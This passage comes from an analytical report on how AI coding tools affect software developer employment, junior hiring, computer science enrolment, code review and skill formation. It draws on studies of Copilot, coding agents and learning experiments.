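| Price of a booking system | Clinics that buy one | Developers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40,000 | 25 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 500 | 100 |
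| $10,000 | 840 | 84 |
| $5,000 | 940 | 47 |

Output per developer doubles at every step. The first doubling multiplies jobs by ten, because the price drops to what a typical clinic would pay. The second cuts jobs by 16 percent and the third by 44 percent, because few clinics still lack a system. Someone who had seen only the first doubling would have correctly estimated a very high elasticity, then wrongly forecast that the next doubling would also add jobs.

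Bessen thinks the same could eventually happen to software if people stopped wanting new or better programs, but doesn't expect it soon. Unlike cloth, software keeps turning into different products. A clinic with a booking system wants text reminders, and after that perhaps a way to fill cancelled appointments. Bessen also points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that textiles, steel and cars had many decades of strong job growth while productivity rose very rapidly. Even if software is on the same path, nobody knows which row of the table it has reached.

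The amount of software could also grow without more developers if customers build it themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) discusses how coding agents let them do so. In the first model, if output per developer doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, there is enough demand for software to employ 41 percent more developers. That gain disappears if customers make 29 percent of the software. For example, a receptionist who has an agent write a small tool for the front desk adds to the amount of software, but nobody is hired to write it.

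### More code, few more users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested how much of the extra code that AI produces ends up as software people use. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and combined public records of their work with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about as active at the same time the previous year. Using the previous year kept most hidden AI use out of the comparison group. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

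Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the combined effects of all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version packaged for users.

| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
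| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (+180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (+30%) |

The increase in output shrinks at every stage because people still have to combine, check and publish what the tools write. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and is distinct from the elasticity of demand. A value as low as 0.25 means that extra code is of little use without extra human work.

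In the fitted model, multiplying the input to a stage by *A* multiplies its output by (0.75*A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3), which never exceeds 1.59, however large *A* becomes. Five such stages separate lines of code from releases, so applying the formula five times shows that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5 percent. Autocomplete, which only helps with writing code, more than tripled lines of code and raised releases by 10 percent, so it had already reached the limit. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by a further 20 percent because they also help with later stages.

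The study is observational, and some developers probably adopt AI just as they start working harder. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two tools unrelated to AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by a lasting 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine. Even if that whole increase came from developers who were about to get busier anyway, the same effect would explain only a small part of the rise in commits after AI adoption. It could explain a larger share of the 30 percent rise in releases, which is a much smaller increase. The 30 percent figure also leaves out any releases that agents working alone made possible, because those agents can't publish releases.

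A jobs forecast depends as much on which output is counted as on the elasticity chosen. If output is measured in commits, jobs in the simple model rise 67 percent with an elasticity of 1.5 and fall 40 percent with 0.5. If it is measured in releases, they rise 14 percent and fall 12 percent at the same elasticities. Releases are closer to what customers pay for, but one release can contain a week's work or a year's.

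Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month, and a long decline in new Android apps stopped. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The researchers measured use by downloads for Android and Chrome, and by ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

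App stores are a poor place to test whether demand for software has been met. Many apps were already free to download, so cheaper development could not attract users by lowering the price, and people have limited time to use their phones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people haven't found them yet, and they had barely a year of data from when developers had agents.

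The study's data also leave out software that companies buy for their staff or write for themselves, such as a clinic's reminder feature. The study still shows that developers can produce far more code without consumers using more apps, so a forecast that predicts jobs directly from the amount of code skips at least two steps.

### Whether AI takes the easy part or the hard part

AI makes developers faster, but Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that it also matters which tasks the machine removes. If it takes the easy tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise. Fewer people can do it, so employment falls and pay rises for those who can. If it takes the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

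Teaching slides from MIT (2026) illustrate this with an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to automation.

| | The machine takes expert tasks | The machine takes easy tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per worker | Up | Up |
| Average expertise in the remaining work | Down | Up |
| Employment | Up | Flat or down |
| Wages | Flat or down | Up |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on four decades of US data, comparing the expertise of the tasks that each occupation lost and gained. They report that automation raised wages and reduced employment where it removed inexpert tasks, and lowered wages and raised employment where it removed expert ones. This explains the long-standing puzzle of why occupations full of routine work often lost jobs while their pay went up.

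Computer programmers fit the pattern only partly. The occupation shrank, as it would if machines took its easy tasks, but pay did not rise faster than prices. One possible reason is that firms retitled their most expert programmers as developers, which would remove the best-paid people from the average for programmers.

In theory, demand for junior developers could rise or fall. If agents take over the easy, routine work that juniors usually do, developers are left with design, judgment and checking. Firms then hire fewer developers, pay them more, and have little use for someone who can do only the routine tasks.

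Alternatively, AI may replace expertise. Learning a large framework (a ready-made structure for building applications) used to take a junior programmer years, but now they can ask an agent how it works. Someone without a degree may be able to do work that once required one. Firms could then hire more people at lower pay, which would help people trying to enter the field but hurt those who have already spent ten years learning the framework.

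The early hiring evidence favours the first version. Firms whose contract reviews with GitHub were scheduled earlier were more likely to adopt Copilot early, so Raymond and Dillon compared them with firms whose reviews came later. Among firms that adopted because of this timing, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The experienced engineers they hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate, as one would expect if the remaining work required more expertise.

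Evidence for the second version comes mostly from studies of individuals. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised commits by 85 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 21 percent among the most active. Less active developers are not necessarily less skilled, but experiments in several occupations have also found that novices gain most from AI. Raymond and Dillon note that firms nevertheless cut back on novices. A tool may make a junior much faster at a task because it can nearly do the task alone.

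AI could increase the number of people who program while reducing the number of junior developers. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) points out that the same task can be expert work in one occupation and inexpert work in another, and uses this to explain why a technology can raise barriers to elite occupations while opening up others. For example, writing a program that lists every patient who missed two appointments is easy for a senior developer but used to be impossible for a clinic's office manager. An AI agent that writes it removes an easy task from the developer's job and lets the office manager do something new.

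### Students respond to forecasts

The number of developers also depends on how many people train, and they decide years before they start work. Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied an old idea about farm prices to engineering students. If students choose degrees based on current salaries, a shortage raises pay and attracts a large class, which pushes pay down when it graduates about four years later. The low pay then discourages the next students, and their small class produces another shortage. Economists call this a cobweb because its path on a supply and demand graph circles the point where the two lines cross.

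Suppose that 100,000 new graduates a year normally start at $80,000, and a sudden shortage raises this to $90,000. Each extra $1,000 attracts 1,600 more students, and each 1,000 extra graduates lower the starting salary by $500. Four years later there are 116,000 graduates and the salary is $72,000. Four years after that there are 87,200 graduates and the salary is $86,400. Each swing is 0.8 times the one before (1.6 × 0.5), so the cycle slowly dies out. If the product were above 1, the swings would grow.

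Students in this model could easily avoid their mistake by noticing that a huge class was about to graduate and choosing another field. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) therefore uses a model in which students look ahead. As QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model* describes it, new engineers join the workforce after a fixed number of years of schooling, wages depend on the number of engineers, and students enrol according to the expected value of all their future wages. Ryoo and Rosen found that enrolment is remarkably sensitive to career prospects and that their model fits the US data reasonably well. A later study of Canadian scientists and engineers, *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, also supports the model.

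Immigration can also shorten the cycle. According to the National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, and the number of engineers has since been able to adjust within about a year. A shortage of new graduates is therefore less likely to last long enough to raise pay much.

Ryoo and Rosen's reply is convincing for ordinary booms and busts, when students can see how many others are enrolling and roughly what engineers do. It is less reassuring now, because looking ahead only helps students who have reliable information. Those choosing a degree in 2026 have heard that programming is finished, that everybody should learn it, and that developers' jobs will grow by 10 percent.

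Enrolment in computer science at US four-year colleges fell by 8.1 percent in the fall of 2025, the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. The decline was steeper in the fall of 2026. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows computer and information science down 12.4 percent at four-year institutions, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students. If both four-year figures hold, enrolment there has fallen by nearly a fifth in two years.

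The 2026 figures are preliminary. *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) reports that only about 46 percent of institutions had submitted data, and that undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose by 0.6 percent, so computer science is not simply following a general decline. The graduate figure is harder to interpret, because new limits on student loans took effect this year and enrolment in master's programmes fell overall.

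Figures from individual universities show how sharply enrolment in computer science reversed. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the number of undergraduates in the subject at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors in computer science and 34 juniors. Across the University of California, enrolment in the subject fell in 2025 for the first time since the dot-com bust, with declines at every campus except San Diego, according to GovTech's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*.

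The number of degrees awarded lags behind students' choice of major. In its 2025 survey of university departments, the Computing Research Association found that the number of new computer science majors had fallen by 12.9 percent but total enrolment by only 4.1 percent, because the large earlier classes were still studying. It expects the number of degrees to level off and then decline. The decline has already begun at Stanford, which awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science this year, a fall of almost 14 percent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*).

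Some students who enrol will also leave. According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), 85.0 percent of computer science students who started a bachelor's degree in 2024 were still in college a year later. That was the lowest figure among the ten largest fields, compared with 93.1 percent in engineering.

The drop in computer science enrollment fits both theories. Students who look only at the present would avoid the field after several years of weak hiring, caused partly by higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom. Students who look ahead would avoid it if they expect AI to take over junior work. But forward-looking students should start to return once they see how small the coming classes are, unless they think jobs are disappearing even faster. Students who look only at the present, as in Freeman's theory, would return only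 after starting salaries had risen.

A forecast that many people believe changes the job market it describes. If warnings about AI have persuaded a fifth of programming students to study something else, the rest will face less competition for jobs in 2030, and the warnings will look exaggerated. Employers can instead make a forecast come true for a while. A firm that expects agents to replace juniors within two years may stop training them now, before the agents are good enough.

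Suppose 100 graduates compete for 80 junior jobs, and by 2030 the number of graduates has fallen to 80. If firms still offer 80 jobs, every graduate can get one. If firms cut their offers by 40 percent, as the Copilot adopters did when hiring junior software engineers, there are 48 jobs, enough for three in five graduates. If there were still 100 graduates, fewer than half would get a job.

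## How do code generators change what junior developers do?

Whether firms keep hiring juniors depends partly on how much a junior can get done with AI compared with a senior who has the same tools. Juniors seemed to gain most in the first experiments, which tested autocomplete, but studies of coding agents so far do not show the same pattern.

### Do juniors gain more than seniors?

Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked recruited developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those who had GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster, so a one-hour task would take about 27 minutes. Peng and colleagues thought such tools might help people move into software careers. But the task was small, and the developers didn't have to fit their code into an existing system or get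 it past a reviewer, as a junior in a firm must. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials of Copilot's early autocomplete version in ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers in 2022 or 2023, and to their colleagues some weeks or months later. Across the 4,867 developers in the trials, those who used the tool completed 26 percent more pull requests a week. The 95 percent confidence interval, about 6 to 46 percent, is wide for a study of that size.

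The interval is wide because trials inside firms rarely go as planned. In the first two weeks, only 8.5 percent of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent, but by April so many people in the comparison group wanted Copilot that Microsoft ended the trial early. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42 percent of its participants. Including that experiment would lower the combined gain from 26 to 21 percent.

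In these trials, the newer half of Microsoft's staff and the half in lower-level jobs each gained more from Copilot than their colleagues did. Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels, so all the trials' evidence about juniors comes from one firm.

The best evidence on how coding agents affect developers at different levels of seniority comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers had the code editor Cursor and later the agent Claude Code, with no cap on spending. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

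He and colleagues attribute only part of that doubling to each developer's own use of AI. They compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. It may reflect better models and automated reviewers that everyone shared, or something unrelated to AI.

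| Study, and how it divides developers | Less experienced | More experienced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues, autocomplete, by time at Microsoft | +39% pull requests | +13% |
| Cui and colleagues, autocomplete, by job level at Microsoft | +40% | +7% |
| He and colleagues, mostly agents, by job level at one company | +27% (below senior) | +42% (senior), +39% (staff) |

The order of the groups reverses in the last row, but chance could explain the difference in every row. If Copilot had helped both groups at Microsoft equally, a gap as large as the one by time at the company would still appear about one time in five, and a gap as large as the one by job level about one time in eight. He and colleagues found no significant difference between engineers at different levels.

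Cui and colleagues also compared everybody who was offered Copilot with everybody who was not, whether or not they used it. Those offered it made 15 percent more pull requests among newer staff and 5 percent fewer among longer-serving staff, a statistically clear difference. But newer staff were also more likely to start using Copilot and to keep using it, so this doesn't show that a junior who uses it gains more than a senior who does.

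None of these groups matches the usual idea of a junior developer. Microsoft's "newer" half had been at the company for less than the median tenure of between two and four years, so it could include someone with fifteen years' experience elsewhere. The study by He and colleagues had data only on job titles, and a developer can stay below the senior level for many years.

Other studies disagree in much the same way as those in the table. Demirer and colleagues found in GitHub data that autocomplete raised commits far more among the least active developers than among the most active. But He and colleagues report that a study by Daniotti and others, published in *Science* this year, found that the gains from AI coding went mostly to experienced developers. In METR's trial, experienced developers were slower with AI, but the trial included no juniors for comparison.

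Agents might favour experienced developers, though autocomplete did not, because an agent writes a whole change, and somebody has to ask for the right thing and notice when the result is wrong. Autocomplete supplies only the next line, which a senior developer would have known anyway. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives this some support. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic's 400,000-Session Study Shows Domain Expertise Multiplies, Not Replaces, Coding Work* reports that experts succeeded much more often than novices, while people who were not programmers did nearly as well as software engineers on average. If so, the expertise that helps is in the program's subject, which a junior developer may not know any better than an outsider does. However, Anthropic sells the tool, and the sessions are not a random sample of anyone's work.

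Junior developers probably gain more than seniors from autocomplete, but that finding has not held up as a general rule. With agents, the best guess is that juniors gain about as much as seniors or somewhat less, so a firm that hired juniors hoping agents would close the gap with seniors would be taking a risk.

A much larger trial should settle some of this. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), Bennett and colleagues at Stanford registered a one-day experiment in August with 6,806 employees of an IT services firm based in India. They randomly assigned developers to no AI, Copilot with a weaker model, or Copilot with stronger ones, and balanced the groups by time at the firm (under three years, three to eight, and more than eight). Participants had seven hours for fourteen programming tasks in an application whose code had never been online. Half of the tasks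 came with an exact specification, and for the rest participants had to work out the requirements from the transcript of an interview with a non-programmer.

Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would give more help to people with more coding knowledge and experience, and that it would help less with the interviews. Their registration contains no results. The researchers dropped every task that the best model solved at its first attempt, so the experiment covers only work that AI could not yet do alone. Like most experiments on the subject, it is short. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) points out that the well-known studies follow tasks over weeks or months and none follows careers.

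### Less typing, more checking

The first change researchers saw in the mix of work was a move towards coding. Hoffmann and colleagues studied open-source projects around the public release of Copilot in June 2022. They chose GitHub because it records in detail what each member of a remote team does, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *GenAI and the nature of work* (2025). Maintainers, the people who look after a shared project, put more of their effort into code and less into managing the project. Maintainers are mostly experienced, so the result is little direct evidence about juniors. It does show that people may do more of a task when a tool makes it easier, although a simple count of hours saved would suggest the opposite.

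Juniors in open source seem to have reacted differently. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, linked open-source developers to US public companies and compared their work before and after Copilot's launch. Senior developers coded more efficiently. For less established developers, work done with AI became a weaker signal of ability, plausibly because employers can no longer be sure that someone who submits a tidy bug fix could have found the bug without Copilot. These developers turned to creating more valuable projects of their own. The study is a working paper about unpaid public work, and juniors in firms usually can't choose to start their own projects.

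With agents, developers type much less. At He and colleagues' company, AI wrote about 90 percent of pull requests by the spring of 2026, according to the labels the company attached to them. Few firms are likely to be that far along. Salivio's *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (2026) describes a survey by the job-board company DevITJobs, which collected 15,729 responses from IT professionals across Europe. In that survey, 45 percent said they wrote half or less of their code themselves, and 16 percent said they wrote less than a tenth, so more than half said they still wrote most of their code by hand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and finds traces of AI in only 17 percent by mid-2026. The true share may be higher, because pasted-in code usually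 leaves no trace.

Developers spend some of the time they save on typing on checking AI-written code. Only 4 percent of the DevITJobs respondents trusted such code completely, and 59 percent said they always verified it. Built In's *96 Percent of Developers Don’t Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?* reports almost the same level of distrust among more than 1,100 enterprise developers, from a survey by a company that sells code-checking tools. In BairesDev's *Dev Barometer · Q3 2026*, 67 percent of developers reported spending more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier, and 60 percent reported more mental effort. BairesDev sells software development and has an interest in showing that skilled people are still needed. It also found that developers now spend more time on review than on writing new code. That would be a large change from mid-2024, when the Microsoft developers surveyed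 by Kumar and colleagues spent about twice as much time on coding as on code review.

Developers in surveys also disagree widely about how much code generators help. In the DevITJobs survey, nearly half of respondents estimated that their output had improved by 50 percent or more. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY and found that 86 percent were satisfied with Copilot, but about 60 percent thought it saved them less than an hour a week, which is 2.5 percent of a forty-hour week. BNY's developers had an older kind of tool and worked in a bank, which may explain much of the difference. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because both are self-reported and METR's trial showed that developers can misjudge how much these tools help them.

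### What more pull requests do and do not mean

A junior developer who submits twice as many pull requests has not necessarily done twice as much useful work, since people may split their changes to meet a target. He and colleagues checked for such splitting and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company also shipped more new features per developer, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise.

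Those checks rule out the crudest kinds of gaming and a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't measure what the code was worth. At April 2026 levels of AI usage, pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old faults, or they may have been repairing faults that AI had just introduced. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the list of reported bugs. A low share of reversals doesn't prove much either when fewer people look closely at each change, since a developer can only undo a mistake that someone has noticed.

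The gains also varied with the age of the code repository. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories the company had created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12 percent and could have been zero. A junior developer whose first job is to maintain an older system may get very little of the advertised speedup.

### Who checks a junior's work?

The number of pull requests at He and colleagues' company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company filled the gap with AI reviewers.

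| Share of pull requests | Before | By spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total grew so much, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11). A developer who used to submit 21 pull requests a month, with colleagues commenting on 39 percent of them, got comments on about eight. A developer who now submits 44, with comments on 21 percent, gets comments on about nine. On these averages, developers get about as much written feedback as before, spread over twice as much work. Juniors may get more or less than the average, but He and colleagues do not report review by seniority.

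Code review has also become less thorough at other organisations. In *Comprehension Audits*, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the typical gap between those and AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 percent on those with no sign of AI. Larger pull requests may explain part of the drop. If they grew as much as they did at He and colleagues' company, and each still drew the same number of comments, comments per thousand lines would have fallen to 57 percent.

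Reviewers may leave fewer comments on AI-written code without finding it easier to review. After accounting for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments after the mandate and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. They also cite research by Xu and others that found the extra output left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

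Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 people at BNY, including three with less than three years' experience and three managers. One interviewee described juniors who used AI to optimise code for the wrong thing, which others then had to spend time fixing. A manager wondered how thoroughly junior engineers tested their code. Another feared that a newcomer would accept anything that worked. These are experienced colleagues' worries, and nobody counted how often the problems occurred. But they suggest that the time AI saves juniors may be offset by extra time their reviewers spend.

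Some juniors also get less time with senior developers. In the 2025 AI Impact Report from LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 38 percent of respondents agreed that AI tools had reduced direct mentoring.

### Which tasks juniors hand over

In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) give the closest view of a junior developer's day. They interviewed 13 interns and junior developers at software companies in Brazil, none with more than about two years in the job. They recruited them through a personal network and LinkedIn, and stopped interviewing when new interviews added no new themes. A sample like this can show what juniors experience, but not how common those experiences are.

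Twelve of the 13 juniors used AI at work. They gave it web page layout, automated tests, the first version of new projects, and simple code that creates, reads, updates and deletes records, and also used it to debug and to summarise existing code. They kept architecture, business rules and anything that depended on several code repositories, along with jobs that were quicker to do by hand. The thirteenth junior refused to use AI because colleagues could recognise its style, but divided the work in much the same way.

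The juniors mostly explained this division by what they could check. One used AI only for "things I already know how to do", because otherwise they couldn't judge the answer. Two others had used it for things they didn't know how to do. A junior at a financial technology company let AI write a business rule without understanding it, the client noticed the mistake, and the team had to roll back operations. An intern used AI to connect an application to Google Maps and still felt uneasy about the result after asking a colleague to review it.

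Bastos and Ribeiro see this rule as their main finding, but it is probably closer to what juniors think they should do than to what they always do. Most of the same people said AI let them read code they did not know, finish tasks in languages they had not mastered, and add libraries they had never used. They couldn't have checked all of that properly. There is a similar gap in their answers about dependence. Nearly all said AI makes developers dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them.

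Junior developers' conversations with senior colleagues changed more consistently. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors no longer asked seniors how to write something or which library to use, and instead asked whether their solution fitted the company's conventions and business rules. One junior now arrives with "a much more elaborate question". Seniors may well prefer these questions, but juniors have to know enough to ask them.

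If a clinic's receptionists complained that patients who rebook get two messages, a team might once have given the fault to its newest developer, who would have spent a day reading the booking system's code to find it. An AI agent may now find it in minutes. The junior developer still has to ask someone whether a patient who moves an appointment from Tuesday to Wednesday should get a new reminder at once or the usual one the day before, and then check that the change does what the clinic wants. Most of the reading is gone, which may be a loss, since it was also how the junior learned that the system had two lists of patients.

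Other people can now pick up such tasks too. One of the Brazilian juniors blamed AI for the higher barrier to entry because it "builds the code that juniors used to write", and thought one senior with AI could sometimes do the work of a team. Another described a product manager who used a chat tool to carry out operations that used to need a developer. In He and colleagues' data, managers gained the most of any group, at 86 percent, probably because they had written little code before and could now make small changes themselves. Nobody has measured how many of those changes would otherwise have gone to a junior.

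Some juniors do more than watch. One engineer with a year's experience at a large technology company described running several AI agents on five or six tasks at once, then reviewing and testing the results. Many people expect seniors to do that work. The company was the only one in the sample with structured AI training, so the example may reflect the employer as much as the person.

### Pressure to use the tools

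Many juniors don't decide for themselves how much to use AI. Of 13 juniors studied in Brazil, three worked in teams whose deadlines assumed they would use it. Eight worked where the company allowed AI but gave no training. One had a senior lead who disliked using AI and taught the job without it. He et al. mention employers that go further, such as Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

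The software company Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 52 percent used AI more than necessary in order to meet their employer's expectations, and 47 percent said their employer judged them on how much they used it and not on the quality of their work. Another finding was that 37 percent feared losing their job if they did not use it. *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* (Woollacott, 2026) covers the same survey and reports that three in ten said AI was already hurting their career progression. Respondents also complained about a lack of hands-on learning and the time verification takes. In the DevITJobs survey, 67 percent had noticed more pressure to be productive because of AI.

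These figures cover developers in general, and people who feel strongly about AI may be more likely to respond. But if half of developers use AI partly for show, usage figures, including the shares of AI-written code that companies publish, overstate how useful developers find it. The study by He and colleagues partly addresses this. Output hardly moved when the target was announced, but it rose as each developer used AI more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output over nine months, average users gained between 5 and 26 percent, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may simply use AI more, so a manager can't expect to triple a junior's output by requiring heavy use.

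The pressure also shows in working hours. The average developer at the same company went from 14.1 to 15.2 active days a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. These changes account for at most a fifth of the extra output, but they leave less slack, which juniors need more than most developers. Bastos and Ribeiro found that some juniors do certain tasks by hand or practise in their own time so as not to lose the skill. Juniors whose deadlines are set on the assumption that they will use an agent have to find that time elsewhere.

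## Do junior developers who use these tools still learn to program?

How well a skill pays in five or ten years will depend on how many people have it as well as how many employers want it. Most of the senior developers of the early 2030s are juniors or students now, and they are giving AI much of the work that earlier juniors learned from. In a hypothetical country, 100 people start as developers each year, and 70 of them learn to trace difficult bugs to their causes. If only 80 people start and half of them learn this, the yearly supply falls from 70 to 40. If AI took over much of the debugging and employers needed only 50 such people a year instead of 70, they would still be 10 short, so pay for debugging could rise.

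No study has followed junior developers through their careers with AI, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments lasting an hour or two and from interviews about how juniors learn at work.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the most direct test. They paid 52 Python programmers $150 each to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a website. Shen did the research on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want the result they got.

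After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and to fetch records and handle missing ones. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The other half could only search the web and read the instructions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. The quiz had no code-writing questions because syntax mistakes are easy to fix with an AI query or web search.

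The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also describes the gap as 17 percent, but the 4.15-point difference it reports is 15 percent of the 27 points available. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time and nobody with it did.

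The gap was widest on debugging questions. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them probably taught people what the quiz asked about.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

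| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
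| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. They took about 23 minutes, slightly less than the twelve in the first three rows. The groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that a junior who asks for explanations loses nothing. Curious or able people may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

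Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less. The trial is therefore better evidence about how fairly experienced programmers pick up a new tool, which juniors have to do constantly, than about how people learn to program. It tested a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because an agent's user has even less to do.

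### Understanding code that AI wrote

Junior developers often start by changing code that others wrote. Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, had ten undergraduates add features to an existing web application of 3,818 lines. With Copilot, they finished the first task in 14 minutes instead of 21 and passed 6.3 of 13 automated tests instead of 4.2. All ten worked without Copilot first, so practice probably explains some of the gain. The study did not test understanding, but students said they worried about not knowing how or why Copilot's suggestions worked.

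*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) repeated the experiment and added a comprehension test. Copilot again raised performance but did not improve understanding of the code. One student passed all 13 programming tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. Students who get more done and understand as much as before have not lost anything.

Other experiments did find a loss. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) gave 69 people (47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers) two programming tasks each, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. After each task, an AI model wrote questions about the code the participant had just produced, such as why they had chosen a certain method, and the team discarded the trivial ones.

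Participants completed more of the task with AI, scoring a median of 84 points out of 100, compared with 35 without it. Their median score on the questions was 87.5 percent with AI and 100 percent without. After adjusting for experience, the task and other differences, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 11. That reduction seems modest given that participants completed about twice as much work with AI.

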